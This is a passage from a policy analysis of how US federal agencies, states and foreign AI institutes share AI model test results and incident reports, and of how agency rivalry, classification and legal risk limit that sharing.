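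The testing center could avoid some of these problems by separating the details of the threat from the identity of the developer. California needs to know which software is vulnerable, how an attack would work and how soon it might come, but not whose model the center tested. The center could give the threat details to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could warn the states without naming the developer. The 9/11 Commission proposed a similar separation for intelligence reports.

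This does not work for the FTC, which needs the developer's name, what the developer knew and what it told customers. The developer would object most strongly to the FTC getting that information. Sharing with the FTC therefore discourages candour much more than sharing with the emergency office does, and a rule that treats all recipients alike will either frighten developers or leave utilities without a warning.

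There is also a risk that the most serious findings will be shared the least. Pistillo and Stix recommend tighter security, including classification if necessary, as a model approaches an agreed "red line" of unacceptable risk. This makes sense for instructions that could help an attacker, but if it applied to the whole finding, the emergency office would get the least information when it had the most to prepare for. They also propose that institutes in different countries exchange findings if the recipient's security is good enough, so a British tester might hear of the danger before a Californian official.

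### Safe harbours and a common reporting hub

A safe harbour could protect developers that report problems, as the April 2020 safe harbour protected companies that shared health data. A single hub could collect reports and pass them on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes versions of both. It recommends a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses the testing centre, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. It also recommends giving CISA long-term authority to support an industry centre where companies share information about AI threats. The paper's contributors include insurers, who need such data to set prices, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

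Their model for the database is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, began a reporting scheme in 1975. It handed the scheme to NASA the following year because it thought people would report more to a body that did not regulate them. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

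Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, while Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. If the three were the same size and had incidents in proportion to their use, a guess at any one of them would be right about 27% of the time. The details of an incident would often identify the company. California will face the same problem in 2027, when its emergency office must begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents.

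A safe harbour that does not depend on anonymity would have to limit what agencies do with a report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for hacking threats. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical details in the prescribed way, and it bars agencies from using those details to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. But Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and then revived it for short periods. A developer deciding whether to report would want protection that will still be in force if an agency later investigates.

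The main objection to any such promise is that it could protect developers who deserve punishment. A company that had ignored its engineers' warnings might report the resulting incident to keep the report out of court. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the facts in it, so that an investigator can still subpoena the company's records. This limits abuse, but because the FTC already demands such records, a developer might see little value in protecting one more document. Waiving penalties for prompt and honest reports, as the FAA does, would benefit developers more, but it would also let some careless ones escape a fine.

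The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers. A common hub would also have great power over agencies that need the information it holds. Under SB 53, California may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not require developers to tell the state. That would spare developers from filing twice, but California would then depend on the federal hub to pass on the information it needs. The FDIC similarly relied on the Office of Thrift Supervision.

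Such a hub may soon exist. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first official meeting, so the system may begin without a legal safe harbour. The cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June executive order created is separate and deals with flaws in ordinary software, not incidents involving AI models.

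Most of these proposals protect the developer and do little for the official who decides whether to pass a report on. Just as the pandemic notices protected English GP practices, Congress could protect these officials by listing which agencies may receive the center's test results, which parts each may see, and what each may do with them. An employee who followed the list would have clear authority under the Trade Secrets Act, and developers would know in advance where their information might go. The list could go into a bill like the one the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 to put the testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

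## AI oversight: rivalry and mistrust between authorities

American officials fought for much of 2026 over which agency should test advanced AI models, and a law listing who may receive the testing center's results would have to settle that question. Press reports cover the fight in detail but include much less about agencies refusing one another information, so any account of how the fight affects sharing is still mostly prediction.

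### How Washington divides the work

The June executive order gives most of the formal authority to security agencies. Under the published text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified hacking test and design the voluntary framework for early access. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the testing center. But the NSA's director, who decides whether a model crosses the threshold, is required to consult only the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

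The center still handles much of the government's contact with developers. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews of new models, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

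| Body | Main task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center (Commerce) | Tests models under agreements with developers | Cannot compel anyone, and has little formal role in the classified test |
| NSA | Helps build the classified test and decides which models cross the threshold | Expertise in hacking does not extend to biology or chemistry |
| CISA | Helps build the test, and helps states and utilities get defensive tools | Has lost about a third of its staff |
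| Treasury | Helps build the test and runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | New to AI |
| Director of National Intelligence | Leads intelligence on foreign AI and chairs the Super Intelligence Force | The force has not yet settled who does what |

The director's intelligence role comes from a presidential memorandum that accompanied the order. The memorandum, summarised in Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, does not mention Commerce. Horizon also notes that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier, which suggests how quickly these responsibilities can change.

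The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Part of its job is to determine the federal government's responsibilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Scott Kupor, a co-chair, told Curi that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That would put some of the records outside government.

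Clayton oversees the NSA's intelligence work as intelligence director, and as acting national cyber director he is one of the officials the NSA must consult about models. A civilian tester may doubt that he is neutral in a dispute between Commerce and the NSA.

### The fight over testing

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the testing center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new center for evaluating AI models inside the intelligence director's office. That same week, the testing center took down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly because of "sensitivity" at the White House. One of the sources behind these reports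 described a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*).

A third camp wanted less oversight of any kind, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Trump postponed an early version of the executive order without warning Cairncross or Bessent, Lawfare reported. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares a May draft with the signed text. Under the draft, the security agencies were to consult the director of NIST, but under the final order they were to consult the Commerce Secretary through that director. The change made little practical difference to testing, but it gave the Commerce Secretary a formal place in the process.

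In June officials told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House, in a letter released by his office (2026), to let the center publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were to report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the center. If that arrangement survived Cairncross's replacement, some of the testers now report to Clayton.

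This is good evidence of competition for control over testing. Much of it comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to damage a rival, but some of it does not depend on them. The page disappeared from the center's website, and the order leaves Commerce out of the NSA's decision. None of the evidence shows that one agency refused to give another a test result. The center's staff stopped publishing on instructions from above, though the effect on an agency that relied on the public reports is the same as if they had chosen to stop.

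Better sharing might not have changed the most contested decision of that summer, the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The center seems to have tested one of them days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, a struggle among presidential advisers decided the matter, and the tests had little influence. It is not public whether those advisers saw the results.

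### Agencies that lacked access

CISA helps banks, power companies and other essential services defend themselves against hackers. In April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the agency did not have Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had decided not to release it publicly. More than 40 companies and organisations had it. The testing center was reportedly evaluating it, and the NSA was using it even though its parent, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

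Anthropic controlled access to the model and had briefed CISA on its capabilities, so CISA's lack of access is not clearly a case of one agency withholding information from another. The NSA and the center could have given CISA their own findings, but it is not public whether they did or whether CISA asked. CISA was also short of staff and may not have had enough people to press for access or use the model well. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials.

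The NSA has had trouble too, with parts of it temporarily losing access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). One part of the government had accidentally cut off another, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". An agency with its own access can check the center's conclusions and does not depend on its goodwill, much as the FBI would not have depended on the NSA if the bureau had built its two antennas. But such an agency also has less reason to exchange results. In the experiment by Berg and colleagues, players who started with more information shared less.

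### What classification does to partners

The June order says the government will share its classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with states or allies. It also tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and utilities get access to powerful models where appropriate. A water company could therefore use a model to look for flaws in its own systems while its staff are not allowed to see the government's assessment of what that model can do.

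The unpublished framework for early access has a similar effect. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. A state regulator may know less about the arrangement than the companies it regulates.

Among foreign partners, classification favours those with old intelligence ties. Britain, Canada and Australia exchange signals intelligence with the NSA under Five Eyes. Britain's AI Security Institute is especially well placed because its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea also have AI institutes or equivalent bodies that work with the American one, but they are outside Five Eyes. If more testing moves from the center to the NSA,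 these countries stand to lose the most, even if no American official intends to exclude them.

### The prize for becoming the lead agency

The turf models predict that agencies will share least while the lead role is still open and valuable. The center's budget shows what might be at stake. It is about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would authorise $100 million for the center, while a narrower bill would raise its funding to $20 million.

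Suppose the center has developed a better test of hacking ability. If it gave the test to the NSA, the NSA's feedback would be worth $2 million to the center. But the test would also improve the NSA's work, making the NSA 5 percentage points more likely to become the lead agency in the center's place. These two figures are invented. If the lead agency gets the $100 million, the center stands to lose $85 million, and 5% of that is $4.25 million, so the center withholds the test. If only the extra $5 million is at stake, the expected loss is $0.25 million, so the center shares it. Above a stake of $40 million, the expected loss exceeds the value of the feedback.

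In the model by Herrera and colleagues, a large prize makes agencies of middling capability withhold information, and the center fits that description better than its rivals. On hacking, the NSA has far more staff and money than the center, while CISA is too depleted to do much alone. On biological weapons, the Energy Department's national laboratories are stronger than the center and the NSA is weaker. The center has excellent researchers, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, but few of them, so it is good enough to work alone but likely to lose a direct comparison.

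That prediction holds only if each agency's work adds to the other's. If the NSA and the center run much the same hacking tests, the second set adds little to the first. In that version of the model, the stronger agency withholds and the weaker one shares, so the NSA would be more likely to withhold. The center might add more on biology, where the agencies' knowledge differs more, so they could behave differently depending on the subject.

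The center's known conduct does not fit the prediction especially well. Since November 2024 it has led the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who jointly test AI models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says the taskforce had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, during the fight over who should be in charge. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with the testers as well. A small body that fears losing its role may share information to make itself useful, and if it cannot publish, it has few other ways to get noticed. It could still hold back its best material, which a count of member agencies would not reveal.

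### Federal officials and the states

The federal government and the states disagree about whether states should regulate AI developers at all, which gives them a reason for mistrust that the NSA and the center do not have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Congress has not settled the question. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws too broadly for most Democrats, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

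The Commerce Department houses the center that tests AI models and is also responsible for identifying state laws to challenge. California's emergency office may forward incident reports to federal agencies, and the center would be an obvious recipient. But a California official could worry that the department would use the reports to argue that the state demands too much from developers. The official would not have that worry about sending a report to New York.

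States are also suing OpenAI, which federal officials are investigating. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The FTC also sent OpenAI its subpoena on 14 October, so the states and the FTC may each soon have documents that would help the other.

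For the states, the main danger in sharing evidence is that the FTC will use it to reach a quick settlement. OpenAI could then tell a state court that a federal agency had already dealt with the problem. The December 2025 order asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules on what AI models say, so the states would be helping an agency that might argue against their powers in another case. A state that hands over its lawyers' notes without a written agreement may also lose the right to keep them from OpenAI.

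The FTC, by contrast, would risk a state using FTC documents in open court, or citing them as proof that federal oversight had failed and that state laws were needed. Companies might also fight the FTC's demands harder if they expected their answers to reach nine more plaintiffs.

State and federal authorities can still cooperate despite these risks. In 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon together, and state and federal lawyers routinely sign agreements that protect what they exchange. The conflict is also not purely partisan, since Republican-led Florida sued first. So far no refusal to share information has come to light on either side in the OpenAI cases. Lawyers will probably share evidence about past harm to consumers fairly easily, because both sides want to prove it, but will be slower to share anything that bears on who should regulate AI.

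### Sharing between countries

In November 2024 ten governments and bodies, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download that model, so the institutes could compare methods and results without revealing a developer's secrets. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and Britain became its coordinator.

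The American and British institutes went further, signing a memorandum on working together in April 2024 and jointly testing an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release later that year. They then published joint reports, which are about as clear a sign of sharing as outsiders can see. The signs of sharing in 2026 are weaker. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one.

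The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so it may have found more. The American center may also have reported its findings privately. The documents do not show whether the two institutes shared their findings with each other.

British testers have a new reason to be careful about what they tell Washington. Suppose they discover that an American model is much better at hacking than its developer thought. If they tell Washington, officials might restrict exports of the model, as they did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the testers could lose access to it. Bank supervisors in different countries face the same conflict in Holthausen and Rønde's model. There is no evidence that the British institute has held anything back for this reason. It could also tell the developer first, which would get the flaw fixed without involving either government.

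Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026, promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

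Because OpenAI and Anthropic signed, France might hear about an incident at either company from the company itself, even if American officials kept quiet. It has no such promise from Google or Meta. The promise also doesn't cover incidents that only the American government knows about, such as a dangerous result in a classified test, which the developer may not be free to discuss. The lack of a deadline could also delay disclosure. The 2008 memorandum between the SEC and the Federal Reserve had no deadline, and the New York Fed kept what it knew about Lehman's liquidity to itself for weeks.

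### Reasons to expect better than in 2008

Relatively few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them know one another. They move between companies, governments and research groups more than bank examiners did. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a worrying result can reach the prime minister through few intermediaries. People who have worked at two of these organizations know what colleagues at the other would want to hear. This helps because a recipient cannot ask for a record it does not know about.

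Personal ties also have drawbacks. The administration reportedly removed Burns partly because he came from Anthropic, so a background that helps someone understand a developer can also make their own government distrust them. A network built on a few friendships is also fragile, because moving three senior people out of a small center could break more links than any change in the formal rules.

Joint evaluations help more dependably. When testers from several agencies run an experiment together, they all see the result at the same time, so nobody has to decide whether to pass it on. The SEC and the New York Fed shared the stress tests they ran together at Lehman, and most of what they failed to share came from their separate work.

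Having only a few AI developers to oversee does not guarantee that agencies will share information. The SEC's programme in 2008 covered only five firms, and the SEC and the New York Fed still failed to share what they knew about Lehman. With few developers, an agency can ask each one what other agencies have, but a tester that depends on each developer's goodwill may be less willing to share. The center would lose much of its work if one of the main developers withdrew, so it has a strong reason not to upset any of them by passing on an embarrassing result.

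### Signs that would test the prediction

| Sign | If rivalry or mistrust is reducing sharing | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an incident report to a second agency | Longer between rivals than between agencies with separate tasks | Similar for both, or explained by legal deadlines |
| Refused or unanswered requests | More common between close rivals, and for the most useful records | Rare, or spread evenly |
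| Joint publications | Fewer, or limited to models that anyone can download | Regular reports on unreleased models |
| Credits in developers' safety documents | Each institute reports its own findings separately | Several institutes report findings together |
| Evidence in the OpenAI cases | Federal and state lawyers each demand the same documents | They sign a sharing agreement early |

The Super Intelligence Force's deadline in February 2027 offers a rough test of why agencies withhold information. If competition for the lead role is the main obstacle, sharing should improve once the president has assigned the roles and Congress has set the budgets. If sharing does not improve, mistrust or legal caution is a more likely explanation. The comparison will be imperfect because the force is also building an incident reporting system, which could speed up sharing whatever the agencies want. If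 the president names a lead but lets the agencies keep competing for money, the turf models predict little improvement.

Refused requests would be the most direct evidence, but someone would have to record them. Suppose agencies refuse 10% of requests from distant colleagues and 30% of those from close rivals. An auditor would need about 60 requests of each kind to have a good chance (80%) of distinguishing that difference from chance variation. The TRAINS agencies might produce that many in a year, but two national institutes probably would not. The auditor would also have to read some of the files, because an agency that granted 50 routine requests and refused the one that mattered would look very cooperative in the totals.

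Europe may provide the best comparison on speed, because its national authorities must forward reports of serious incidents, while California's emergency office can choose whether to. Once the European rules cover more systems, researchers could compare how long reports take to reach a second authority under each law. If reports arrive much sooner in Europe, that would suggest that a duty to forward them can overcome an agency's reluctance. If European reports also arrive late, the cause is something the duty does not fix, perhaps overworked staff or officials who would rather finish their own investigation first.
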